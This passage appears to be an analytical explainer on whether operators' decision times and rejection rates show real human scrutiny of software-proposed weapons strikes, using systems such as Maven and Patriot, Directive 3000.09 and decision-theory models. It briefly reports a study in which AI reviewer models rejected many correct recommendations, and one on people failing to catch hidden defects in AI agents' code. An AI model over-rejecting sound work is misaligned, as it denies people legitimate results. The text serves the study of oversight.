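# Decision time and rejection rates as evidence of operator scrutiny in weapons engagements

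## How an operator approves, rejects or stops an engagement proposed by a machine

A machine-proposed engagement is an attack on a specific target that software has picked out. The software either recommends the attack or will carry it out unless someone stops it. "Engagement" is the military term for using a weapon against a target. The software may run inside a missile battery or on a map in a headquarters. The operator is the person who decides whether the attack goes ahead, and may be a sergeant at a radar console or a colonel in a command post.

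Decision time, also called decision latency, is the interval between the proposal appearing to the operator and the operator's recorded response. The rejection rate is the share of machine-proposed engagements that operators refuse. Because computers can log both automatically, investigators, commanders and critics use them to judge whether the operator examined the proposal or merely let it through. The meaning of either figure depends first on how the system treats an operator who does nothing.

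### Approval mode and veto mode

In approval mode, no weapon fires until the operator consents. The US military's Maven Smart System broadly works this way. It gathers satellite images, drone video and other reports onto one map and marks possible targets. Officers then accept or reject each one before a unit receives an order to strike. If the officer who must decide next leaves the desk, the candidate waits in a queue and no attack follows.

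In veto mode the system fires unless the operator intervenes. In the automatic setting of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, the computer classifies an incoming object, assigns an interceptor and launches it unless the crew intervenes. The setting exists because a ballistic missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond. The same crew can also choose a semi-automatic setting, in which a person must order the launch.

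If the operator does not respond, the system holds fire in approval mode and attacks in veto mode. An inattentive crew therefore errs by letting real threats through in approval mode and by failing to stop the machine's mistakes in veto mode.

In approval mode, the log holds a decision time for every attack that went ahead, because each one needed an approval. In veto mode, it holds a decision time only for attacks that someone stopped, so when an interceptor launches, the log is the same whether the operator studied the track and agreed with the machine or was looking at another screen.

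Older weapons such as Patriot do a narrow job against a narrow class of objects. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern machine learning into many more settings than those systems covered. As an example, it cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, through Maven in the war with Iran. If the paper is right, approval mode deserves at least as much attention as veto mode, because approval is the usual arrangement where software suggests targets on land, among buildings and people.

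### Four responses and their denominators

An operator in approval mode can approve an attack as proposed, reject it, modify it before letting it proceed (for example, by changing the weapon or choosing a later hour), or abort it after approving it. Each of these actions will appear in a log. Rejections, modifications and aborts are all overrides, because each replaces the machine's proposal with another outcome. A proposal can also lapse if nobody answers before it expires.

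In a hypothetical month, software proposes 200 engagements. Operators approve 150 unchanged, modify and approve 16, reject 14, and let 20 lapse. They later abort 5 of the 150 they approved unchanged.

| Rate | Count | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 14 refusals | 200 proposals | 7% |
| Rejection rate among answered proposals | 14 refusals | 180 answers | 7.8% |
| Modification rate | 16 changes | 200 proposals | 8% |
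| Abort rate | 5 aborts | 166 approved attacks | 3% |
| Override rate | 35 refusals, changes and aborts | 200 proposals | 17.5% |

Counting lapsed proposals as rejections raises the rejection rate from 7% to 17%, although no operator rejected them. A spokesman could therefore truthfully tell reporters that operators overrode the machine in more than one case in six, and a critic that they refused one in fourteen. Neither figure is much use without its denominator.

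Aborts should be recorded separately. Only an approved attack can be aborted, so the abort rate should be calculated as a share of approved attacks. An abort also often has nothing to do with a mistake by the machine. The software may have identified a vehicle correctly, and the operator may call off the strike because a bus has pulled up beside it. That is good evidence that someone was watching, but not that anyone checked the original identification. Modifications raise a similar problem, because an officer who switches to a smaller bomb has usually accepted the target as given.

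In veto mode the operator has no approve button but can stop the launch, which counts as a rejection. With some weapons, the operator can also divert or destroy the missile in flight, which counts as an abort. The denominator of the rejection rate should include every proposal the machine was ready to act on, even those that nobody noticed.

### One engagement, three durations

Durations cause as much confusion as rates. Suppose a drone has kept its camera on a building for forty minutes when, at 14:02:10, software proposes an attack on it. An officer approves the attack at 14:02:30, and an aircraft releases the weapon at 14:05:00.

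| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to approval | 14:02:10 | 14:02:30 | 20 seconds |
| Proposal to release | 14:02:10 | 14:05:00 | 170 seconds |
| Start of watching to release | 13:22:10 | 14:05:00 | 42 minutes 50 seconds |

A report could accurately give any of these as the time spent on the target. Decision time, as defined above, is the 20 seconds. A computer can measure it in the same way for every proposal, but it may not be the best measure of how well anyone knew the building. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists reporting on the war in Gaza about reviews that lasted about 20 seconds, and readers of such a figure need to know which interval was measured.

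Whether 20 seconds was enough depends on facts the log does not record. If the approving officer had followed the drone's video since 13:22, the proposal told him little that was new, and he needed only to confirm that the box on the map enclosed the building he had been watching. If another crew watched the video and the officer saw only one still image and a confidence score, he had just 20 seconds to consider the target. The forty minutes of observation would then count as scrutiny only to the extent that the crew's observations reached him.

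The 150 seconds between approval and release are just as ambiguous, because the officer may have kept scrutinising the target on video, ready to abort, or may have turned to the next proposal in the queue.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. It also requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so their duty continues after approval, through the 150 seconds in the example. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

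The rule governs effort more than outcome. An attacker who checks carefully and is deceived may have complied, and one who checks nothing may have broken the rule even if the target happens to be legitimate. Counting wrong strikes therefore cannot settle whether operators did their duty, so evidence about the checking itself is valuable. The rule also uses the word "feasible", which states commonly take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Twenty seconds of checking may be all that is possible for a missile in flight, but it is hard to defend for a building that will still be there the next day.

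### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on the subject. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two of its definitions fit approval mode and veto mode fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon, which corresponds to approval mode, engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank the candidates and cue them to the operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which corresponds to veto mode, selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can intervene and end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

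The directive sets no minimum decision time or expected rejection rate. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, but that limit applies to the weapon and not to the person's review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists requirements that do concern people: adequate training and doctrine, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. These requirements concern what a crew can do when the weapon enters service. The directive's provisions for monitoring after that cover changes in the system and its surroundings, and a crew that had stopped reading the system's proposals would not obviously trigger them.

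The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that the requirement for "human judgment" does not imply a human in the loop, meaning a person who must consent to each engagement. A commander can supply the judgment by deciding to switch the weapon on in a given place and under given rules.

An operator's approval still affects whether a weapon needs senior review. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A weapon aimed at people is therefore exempt when an operator selects its targets. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so it does not end merely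 because operators approve every proposed engagement.

Software such as Maven may fall outside the directive altogether when it recommends targets and another unit's missile strikes them, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require changing the definition of a weapon system.

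The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The instruction concerns systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not contain the phrase "human judgment". A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to a rapid rewrite and asking how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

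It is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the September date. The requirements described above are therefore those of January 2023, and a later edition may change them. A 2023 statute requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

Congress has not set a number either. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that judgment. Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer could not tell from any of the three whether 20 seconds was appropriate.

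### Three ways of misjudging a proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice further than its accuracy warrants. A conscientious operator can study an image for a full minute and still see a rocket launcher in a blurred shape because the software has labelled it one. The term also covers failures to act when the machine raises no alarm. Decision times and rejection rates can't capture those failures, because the log has no entry for a target the software never proposed.

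Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount correct advice from a machine. An operator who has seen the software make one obvious mistake may start rejecting sound proposals. The rejection rate then rises, which can look like vigilance in the log, even though the operator's decisions have become worse. In air defence, rejecting a sound proposal can lead to the deaths of people the battery protects.

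Rubber-stamping means approving proposals without examining them. Operators may do it whatever they believe about the machine, for example because they are tired or because their commander wants fifty targets by evening. If the machine's proposals are nearly always right, the approvals will be too, so good results can hide the habit for months.

A low rejection rate has at least two explanations. If an operator approves 98 of every 100 proposals, the software may be wrong only twice in a hundred, and the operator may have found both mistakes. Or the software may be wrong twenty times in a hundred, and the operator may have rejected two proposals almost at random and approved the rest. The rejection rate is 2% in both cases, so other evidence, which might include decision time, is needed to distinguish a reliable machine from an inattentive operator.

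## What a rejection rate can and cannot show

A rejection rate depends on both the machine's mistakes and the operator's, so a reliable machine and an inattentive operator can produce the same rate. A short equation separates the two kinds of mistake.

### The equation behind the rate

Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks and an operator accepts or rejects each one. A proposal is wrong if the attack should not go ahead, for example because the supposed launcher is a water tank, or because it is a real launcher parked beside a full school. The error share, q, is the fraction of proposals that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the fraction of wrong proposals that the operator rejects, and the false-rejection rate, f, is the fraction of sound proposals that the operator rejects.

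The queue then holds 1,000 × q wrong proposals, of which the operator rejects a fraction h, and 1,000 × (1 − q) sound proposals, of which the operator rejects a fraction f. Adding the two groups of rejections and dividing by 1,000 gives the rejection rate, R:

R = q·h + (1 − q)·f

The term q·h is the share of all proposals that were wrong and that the operator refused. The term (1 − q)·f is the share that were sound but that the operator refused. An investigator who has only a log of responses knows the sum of these two terms, but not the values of q, h or f.

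Two invented cases show how much that matters. The fractions of a proposal are averages.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Error share (q) | 2% | 20% |
| Catch rate (h) | 90% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 18 | 20 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 9.8 | 8 |
| Rejection rate (R) | 2.78% | 2.8% |
| Wrong attacks approved | 2 | 180 |

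The operator in Case A has good software and checks it well, while the operator in Case B has poor software and misses nine in ten of its mistakes. Their rejection rates differ by no more than 0.02 percentage points, but the operator in Case A approves 2 wrong attacks and the operator in Case B approves 180.

An inspector can't identify the careless operator by checking whether the rejections were correct. In Case A, 18 of about 28 rejections were correct (65%), and in Case B, 20 of 28 were (71%). An inspector who reviewed only the rejections would think slightly better of the careless operator in Case B, because nearly all of that operator's mistakes are among the approvals.

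Suppose an operator examines nothing and refuses 2.8% of proposals at random. This operator is as likely to refuse a sound proposal as a wrong one, so h = f, and the equation reduces to R = f whatever the error share. With the software from Case B, random refusals would stop about 6 wrong attacks and 22 sound ones. The operator would approve the other 194 wrong attacks, which would make up about a fifth of all approvals, the same share as in the queue. The refusals would appear in the log, but they would not show that the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

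Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from a test that makes mistakes. Their solution is to rearrange the equation:

q = (R − f) / (h − f)

If R is 2.8% and f is 1%, a catch rate of 90% implies an error share of 2%, and a catch rate of 10% implies 20%. For the random operator, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. The estimate is also sensitive to f. If the false-rejection rate in Case A were 2% and an investigator assumed 1%, the estimated error share would be 2% when the true figure was 0.9%. Most proposals are sound, so a small change in how often operators refuse sound ones can account for a large part of the refusals. Anyone using the formula has to measure h and f separately, for instance by inserting known mistakes into the queue.

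### What a low rate proves once someone knows the error share

A low rejection rate is much stronger evidence about operator scrutiny when the share of wrong proposals can be estimated from another source, such as analysts who review a sample with more time and better information.

The refusals of wrong proposals cannot outnumber all refusals, so q·h is at most R. Dividing by q gives a ceiling on the catch rate:

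h ≤ R / q

Suppose a share q of all proposals is wrong, the operator rejects a share h of those wrong proposals, and the overall rejection rate is R. The wrong proposals that the operator approved then make up q − q·h of all proposals. Since q·h is at most R, that share is at least q − R. The bound is useful only when R is smaller than q.

Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong, which is the error rate journalists reported for Lavender, Israeli software that marked people as suspected militants, and operators refuse 1% of all proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and operators refuse 10. Even if all 10 refusals were of wrong proposals, operators caught only one mistake in ten and approved 90 wrong attacks. The true number of wrong approvals is probably higher, because 90 assumes that operators never refused a sound proposal. If they refused just 0.5% of the sound ones, they caught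 only 5 or 6 of the 100 mistakes.

The argument doesn't depend on why the operators behaved as they did, including whether they had 20 seconds or 20 minutes, or were bored or afraid. It does require an error share that covers the same proposals as the rejection rate. If analysts can say only that between 6% and 14% of proposals were wrong, the safe figure is 6%, which lowers the minimum from 9% of proposals to 5%.

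A rejection rate also leaves out proposals that lapse unanswered and attacks aborted after approval. In the hypothetical month described earlier, operators refused 14 of 200 proposals, let 20 lapse and aborted 5 after approval, so 39 attacks never happened. If a quarter of the 200 proposals were wrong, operators could have avoided at most 39 of the 50 wrong attacks, so at least 11 went ahead. Someone who subtracted only the 14 refusals would put the minimum at 36 and could accuse the operators of attacks that never took place.

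When the rejection rate R is at least as large as the error share q, it does not show what share of the errors the operator caught. If both are 10%, the operator may have rejected all the wrong proposals and no others, or may have rejected one in ten at random and approved about 90% of the wrong ones.

A low rejection rate shows that the operator did not suffer from algorithm aversion, because it limits the share of sound proposals he or she can have refused. If q is the share of proposals that are wrong, f the share of sound proposals refused and R the overall rejection rate, then (1 − q)·f is at most R. An operator who refuses 1% of proposals when 10% are wrong has therefore refused at most about 1.1% of the sound ones.

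### Short records

A single operator's record may be too short to support any of these calculations. An operator who would refuse 2.8% of proposals in the long run approves each one with probability 0.972. If the proposals are independent, the chance of approving 50 in a row is 0.972^50, or about 24%. Among 40 such operators, about ten would approve all 50 of their proposals by chance, so a commander would be wrong to discipline them for rubber-stamping.

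An operator who has refused none of 50 proposals might have a long-run refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. An operator with a 2.8% rate would have to review 106 proposals before the chance of refusing none fell below 5%. Even over 500 proposals, that operator would refuse 14 on average, but anything from 7 to 21 would be unremarkable, so two operators with recorded rates of 1.4% and 4.2% may have the same long-run rate.

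Records from an accurate machine may also contain no errors for the operator to catch. With the software in Case A, about 36% of runs of 50 proposals contain no wrong proposal. The operator's catch rate over such a run is undefined, and an operator who judged every proposal correctly would leave nearly the same log as one who approved them all without checking.

Proposals are also rarely independent. One badly aligned camera can generate ten mistaken proposals in an afternoon, and nervous operators on a single shift can reject all of them. Fifty proposals from three sensors in the same valley therefore give an investigator less evidence than fifty scattered over a year.

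### Telling proposals apart and being willing to refuse them

An operator's refusals depend on how well the operator can tell wrong proposals from sound ones and how much doubt the operator tolerates before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, measures the two separately.

The theory assumes that each proposal causes the operator some amount of doubt. Wrong proposals cause more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some mistakes look convincing and some genuine targets look odd. The operator refuses a proposal whenever the doubt passes a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between the average doubt caused by wrong proposals and by sound ones. In the simplest version of the theory, it equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a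 bell curve. It is about 3.6 for the operator in Case A, about 1.0 for the operator in Case B, and zero for the random operator.

Suppose that, after a bad strike, a commander tells the operator in Case B to refuse anything doubtful. The operator's eyesight, training and screen do not change, so d′ is still 1.0, but the line for refusing a proposal moves. If the operator now refuses 10% of sound proposals instead of 1%, the predicted catch rate rises from 10% to about 41%, and the rejection rate rises from 2.8% to 16%. Of 1,000 proposals, the operator now stops 81 wrong attacks instead of 20, and 80 sound ones instead of 8.

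Sixty-one fewer wrong attacks is a large gain for the people who would have been attacked, and a commander may think it well worth the lost targets. But the operator is no better at recognising a mistake than before, so the jump in the rejection rate from 2.8% to 16% is not proof that operators had started examining proposals closely.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind, although its reviewers were AI models and not people. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half breaking one of the customer's stated requirements. The experiment varied how detailed an account the recommending model appeared to give of its own checking. The reviewers rejected 99% or more of the flawed recommendations throughout. As the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to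 60%, at least when the evidence lacked labels saying which restaurant it described. The overall rejection rate therefore rose from about 69% to 80%, while the reviewers caught almost no additional flaws. Two of the five models barely shifted. The reviewers also always had proof of each flaw in front of them, which few targeting officers do, so the experiment is better evidence about how to read a rejection rate than about how officers behave.

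Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection as a general way to think about people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same view and lists what can keep reviewers from noticing important cues, including a badly designed interface, too little time with the information and poor training. Fixing any of these should make reviewers better at telling good outputs from bad ones, whereas warnings, blame and production targets mostly change how readily they reject an output.

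### Catching mistakes when mistakes are rare

The catch rate and the error share, treated so far as independent, appear to be linked in people. When a machine makes fewer errors, its operator seems to catch a smaller share of them, which makes a good machine harder to supervise.

Experiments on visual search ask people to find something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. The weapon corresponds to a wrong proposal, which the reviewer must notice. When weapons are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and miss a larger share of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, comparing searches in which the item was present 1% to 30% of the time with searches in which it was present about half the time. When the item was rarer, people were much less willing to say it was there,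 a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether it was there hardly changed. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more when researchers changed only how often the item appeared.

In targeting, the finding means that improving the software may lower operators' catch rate. If engineers cut the error share from 10% to 2% and operators still caught 90% of mistakes, wrong approvals would fall from 10 per 1,000 proposals to 2. If the catch rate slipped to 65% because mistakes had become rare, wrong approvals would fall only to 7, and most of the expected benefit would be lost.

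The effect may be weaker in a command post. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and targeting officers seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported bigger shifts, which suggests that the published average is somewhat too high. However, professional screeners and radiologists were not reliably less susceptible to the effect than novices.

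Adding reviewers does not necessarily catch the errors that a single reviewer misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes among seven students did worse than students working alone, because if each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a particular kind of mistake, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

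A rule that lets any one reviewer block an attack would work better than a vote. Two independent reviewers who each caught 49% of mistakes would together catch 74%. They would also refuse more sound proposals. Officers who share a briefing and a screen are unlikely to be independent, so 74% is optimistic.

### What never enters the count

Every calculation above starts from the proposals that reached the operator, so no rejection rate covers the considerable work software had already done.

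Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives the fullest account of the problem. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a commander whose screen shows one building that software has picked out from many structures while aircraft run low on fuel. The commander can approve or refuse that target, but may never see other possible targets, other readings of the same evidence or the option of waiting. Talbert calls this the triage trap. He distinguishes it from automation bias, which he uses narrowly to mean giving too much weight to the machine's choice when the alternatives are in view. His example of automation bias is the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted the computer's classification over contrary human observations in two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Those crews had the contrary observations available, whereas a commander in the triage trap is not shown any alternatives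 to weigh.

He also describes a training exercise in which the team playing the enemy used software to watch a hotel's cameras. A trainee from the opposing team left by a side door, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the trainee had gone, an analyst rewound the video by hand and spotted a telltale uneven walk. If officers had been approving or rejecting the matches at the top of the list, their rejection rate would not have reflected the trainee's escape.

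Talbert offers the exercise as an illustration, and nobody has published a count of how often targeting software hides the option a commander would have chosen. Human staffs have always filtered the information that reaches commanders, but a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, which is harder with a ranked list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly concludes that by the time a person formally authorises force, the system has already shaped how that person sees the decision.

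Filtering also changes the rejection rate directly. Suppose software generates 1,000 candidates, 200 of them wrong, and an operator rejects half of the wrong ones and 1% of the sound ones. The rejection rate is 10.8%. Engineers then hide the 300 candidates in which the software has least confidence, 150 of which are wrong. The same operator, working exactly as before, now rejects about 32 of the remaining 700, or 4.5%, and approves 25 wrong attacks instead of 100, though 150 sound candidates are never reviewed. A newspaper that compared the two rates without knowing about the filter could easily report that human oversight had become much weaker.

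Operators who modify a proposal usually accept its target, and their changes can inflate the rejection rate. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an American exercise in which software matched weapons to targets that had already been identified. The software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes to generate theirs. An officer who chooses one of the ten turns down nine without questioning the target, so a contractor who logged each option as a separate proposal could report a rejection rate of 90%.

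In the hypothetical month, modifications made up nearly half of the 17.5% override rate. If every modification changed only the weapon or the hour, operators actively stopped only 19 attacks, or 9.5%. Changing the hour can still save lives, for example by delaying a strike on a factory until the workers have gone home.

Rejecting some AI outputs can make an attack more likely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, a program from the software company Palantir that can point out possible civilians near a target. Users confirm or reject those detections, and the results can feed into the assessment of civilian harm. An analyst who rejects a detection removes a reason not to attack, but a rejection rate that included every disagreement with the AI would count that rejection as restraint.

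Finally, the operator can be wrong to override. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from research on algorithms in public services that both laypeople and officials tend to override them in harmful ways, so a legal right to override does not by itself improve decisions. The false-rejection rate in the equation measures this kind of error. Even the excellent operator in Case A was mistaken in more than a third of refusals.

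### The case for reporting the rate anyway

There are good reasons for an army to publish its rejection rates despite these limits. The rate is easy to collect, covers every proposal and does not depend on officers' memories of how carefully they checked. It is also most informative in the situation that worries critics most. If operators refuse none of 3,000 independent proposals, their long-run rejection rate is almost certainly below 0.1%. If at least 1% of the proposals are wrong, operators rejecting at that rate catch at most a tenth of the mistakes. Anyone who still maintains that the operators were checking must argue that the software is wrong less than once in several hundred proposals, which testers can investigate.

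The rate also allows fair comparisons between operators who receive proposals at random from the same queue, since they all face about the same share of wrong proposals. If one operator rejects 6% over thousands of proposals and another rejects 0.5%, differences in the machine's proposals cannot explain the gap. The comparison does not show which operator is right, but a supervisor can use it to decide whom to watch.

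Civilian regulators have used the rejection rate for these reasons. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that analysing how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output is a key part of monitoring risk. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which covers decisions such as those on loans and job applications, the law may treat reviewers' decisions as fully automated if they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI agents in finance, also lists the rejection rate as evidence that human approval is real, along with the time taken to approve, the rate of edits and the quality of a sample of reviews. It warns that if approvals are a formality,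 the agent is in practice more autonomous than its configuration suggests.

Both documents use the rejection rate alongside other evidence. Under the ICO's test, reviewers who routinely agree with a system must show that they scrutinised its outputs. Routine agreement alone does not prove a lack of scrutiny, because reviewers should routinely agree with an accurate system.

If the rate were published alone, officers would also soon start aiming for a particular figure. An officer who knows that headquarters dislikes anything under 3% can reject three proposals in every hundred without opening an image, and will probably choose unimportant ones. On a queue with few mistakes, this makes the rate look better but loses about thirty valid targets per thousand proposals.

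Asking for reasons makes that harder. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for auditors, tells organisations to log each override with the reason for it. When Chen and colleagues' AI reviewers rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the requirement it had broken 98% of the time. An auditor could check an officer's refusals in the same way to see whether they were right only by luck. But approvals need an explanation more than refusals do, and an operator's activity is a poor substitute for one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

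An army that wanted its rejection rate to be useful evidence of scrutiny could publish it with the number of proposals, how it counted those that lapsed, and the date of every change to the software's filter. It would also have independent analysts re-examine a random sample of approvals. In a sample of 200, they would probably find no mistakes, or perhaps one, in Case A and about 37 in Case B.

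## What decision time can and cannot show

Examining a proposal takes time, so decision time seems to be more direct evidence of scrutiny than a rejection rate. It can also be measured for every approval, whereas a rate needs hundreds of proposals before it means much. Most people will conclude that an officer who approves an attack two seconds after the proposal appears did not examine it, though practised people also judge quickly. A confused person can take ten minutes and still get the answer wrong, so a long decision time does not guarantee a sound judgement.

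### Speed, skill and caution

Psychologists explain quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, traces the model's mathematics to the Second World War, when the statisticians Barnard and Wald independently worked out at what point someone receiving a stream of evidence should stop and decide.

In the model, a person keeps a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, and each moment adds a small amount that leans towards the right answer but contains random noise. The person answers correctly if the total reaches a threshold, a, and wrongly if noise drags it down to −a first. The average speed at which the total climbs, v, depends on how clear the picture is and how well the person reads it. The threshold depends on how sure the person wants to be before answering. With the noise set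 to 1, the formulas in Srivastava and Leonard's *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) become:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The function exp raises e (about 2.72) to a power. The factor tanh(av) equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For an accurate person it is close to 1, so the mean time is roughly a/v. The units of time are arbitrary.

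| Operator | Speed of evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Mean time | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Veteran | 2 | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.2% |
| Newcomer in a hurry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Newcomer taking great care | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |

The newcomer and the veteran both take 0.76 units of time on average, but the newcomer makes more than fifty times as many mistakes. The veteran takes in evidence twice as fast and uses that speed to gather more of it before deciding. A supervisor who knows only the average time cannot tell the two apart. Looking at the quickest answers would not help either, because in this simple version of the model, each person's mistakes take as long on average as their correct answers. A very careful newcomer who takes two and a half times as long as the veteran still makes about eight times as many mistakes.

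Expectations also change decision time. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes how people who expect a particular answer start closer to choosing it. If the newcomer knows that nine proposals in ten are sound and so starts halfway towards approval, the average time falls from 0.76 to 0.47. Out of 1,000 proposals, the newcomer's total mistakes fall from 119 to 65, because refusals of sound proposals drop from 107 to 29. But approvals of wrong attacks, the mistakes that kill the wrong people, rise from 12 to 36.

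The model is only an illustration here, because Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to choices made in a single stage and in less than about a second to a second and a half, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. An officer who reads a file, looks at a map and telephones a lawyer goes through many stages, so the formulas do not apply to that officer's times. The model does show that time depends on both skill and caution in the simplest decisions, and there is no reason to expect the times of harder decisions to be easier to interpret.

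### Work done before the clock starts

Decision time begins when the proposal appears, but much of the checking may happen earlier. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the checking into stages. First, someone decides which kinds of person or object the law allows an army to attack. Next, someone chooses a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets, and the features it will use. Then people or objects are sorted, and the particular target is identified and located. An operator who approves one name on a list may take part only in the sorting.

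Wolf notes that the debate about these systems has concentrated on operators and the time they have, and that Israel has answered critics by pointing to the wider targeting process. That answer has some force, because lawyers may have spent weeks on the rule that members of a certain armed group are lawful targets. But that work does not show whether the man named on the screen belongs to the group. If nobody examines his membership before the operator does, the operator's 20 seconds are the only scrutiny it gets.

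Work done before the decision also goes out of date. van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish control exercised before a moral problem arises from control exercised when it arises. People have more time to think beforehand but know less about the circumstances. Someone who spends a morning studying a building cannot tell from that work whether a family has moved in since.

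*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) shows how preparation shortens the recorded time. Participants read data about a university student, predicted whether the student would drop out, saw an AI system's prediction, and then chose again. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each. The second choice took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with the participant's first choice as when it disagreed. Participants who made the second choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those who took more than twenty.

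The researchers concluded that quick participants were taking the task as seriously as slow ones. Accuracy is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%), so a participant who copied it every time would have scored about as well as the quick ones. For many of the quick answers, the participant and the AI had probably reached the same conclusion separately, and such cases tend to be easy. The short times are defensible because the participants had made a first choice, which proves that they had already formed a view. Few targeting logs would contain a comparable first choice.

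People who supervise AI agents (software that carries out whole tasks by itself) also do much of their checking early. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on what an agent could touch, agreed a plan with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. Several put effort into the plan to shorten the review, and timing only the final review would not have measured that effort.

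The interviews also show that earlier work does not necessarily make up for a quick review. Some developers treated the agreed plan as proof of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. The equivalent in targeting would be an officer who helped write the criteria for a target list and then approves every name on it because the criteria were good.

### Elapsed time and person-minutes

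Decision time is elapsed time. Person-minutes, the sum of the minutes each person spent on a proposal, are a better measure of the human attention it received. Either figure can be ten or more times the other.

| Arrangement | Elapsed time per proposal | Person-minutes per proposal |
|---|---|---|
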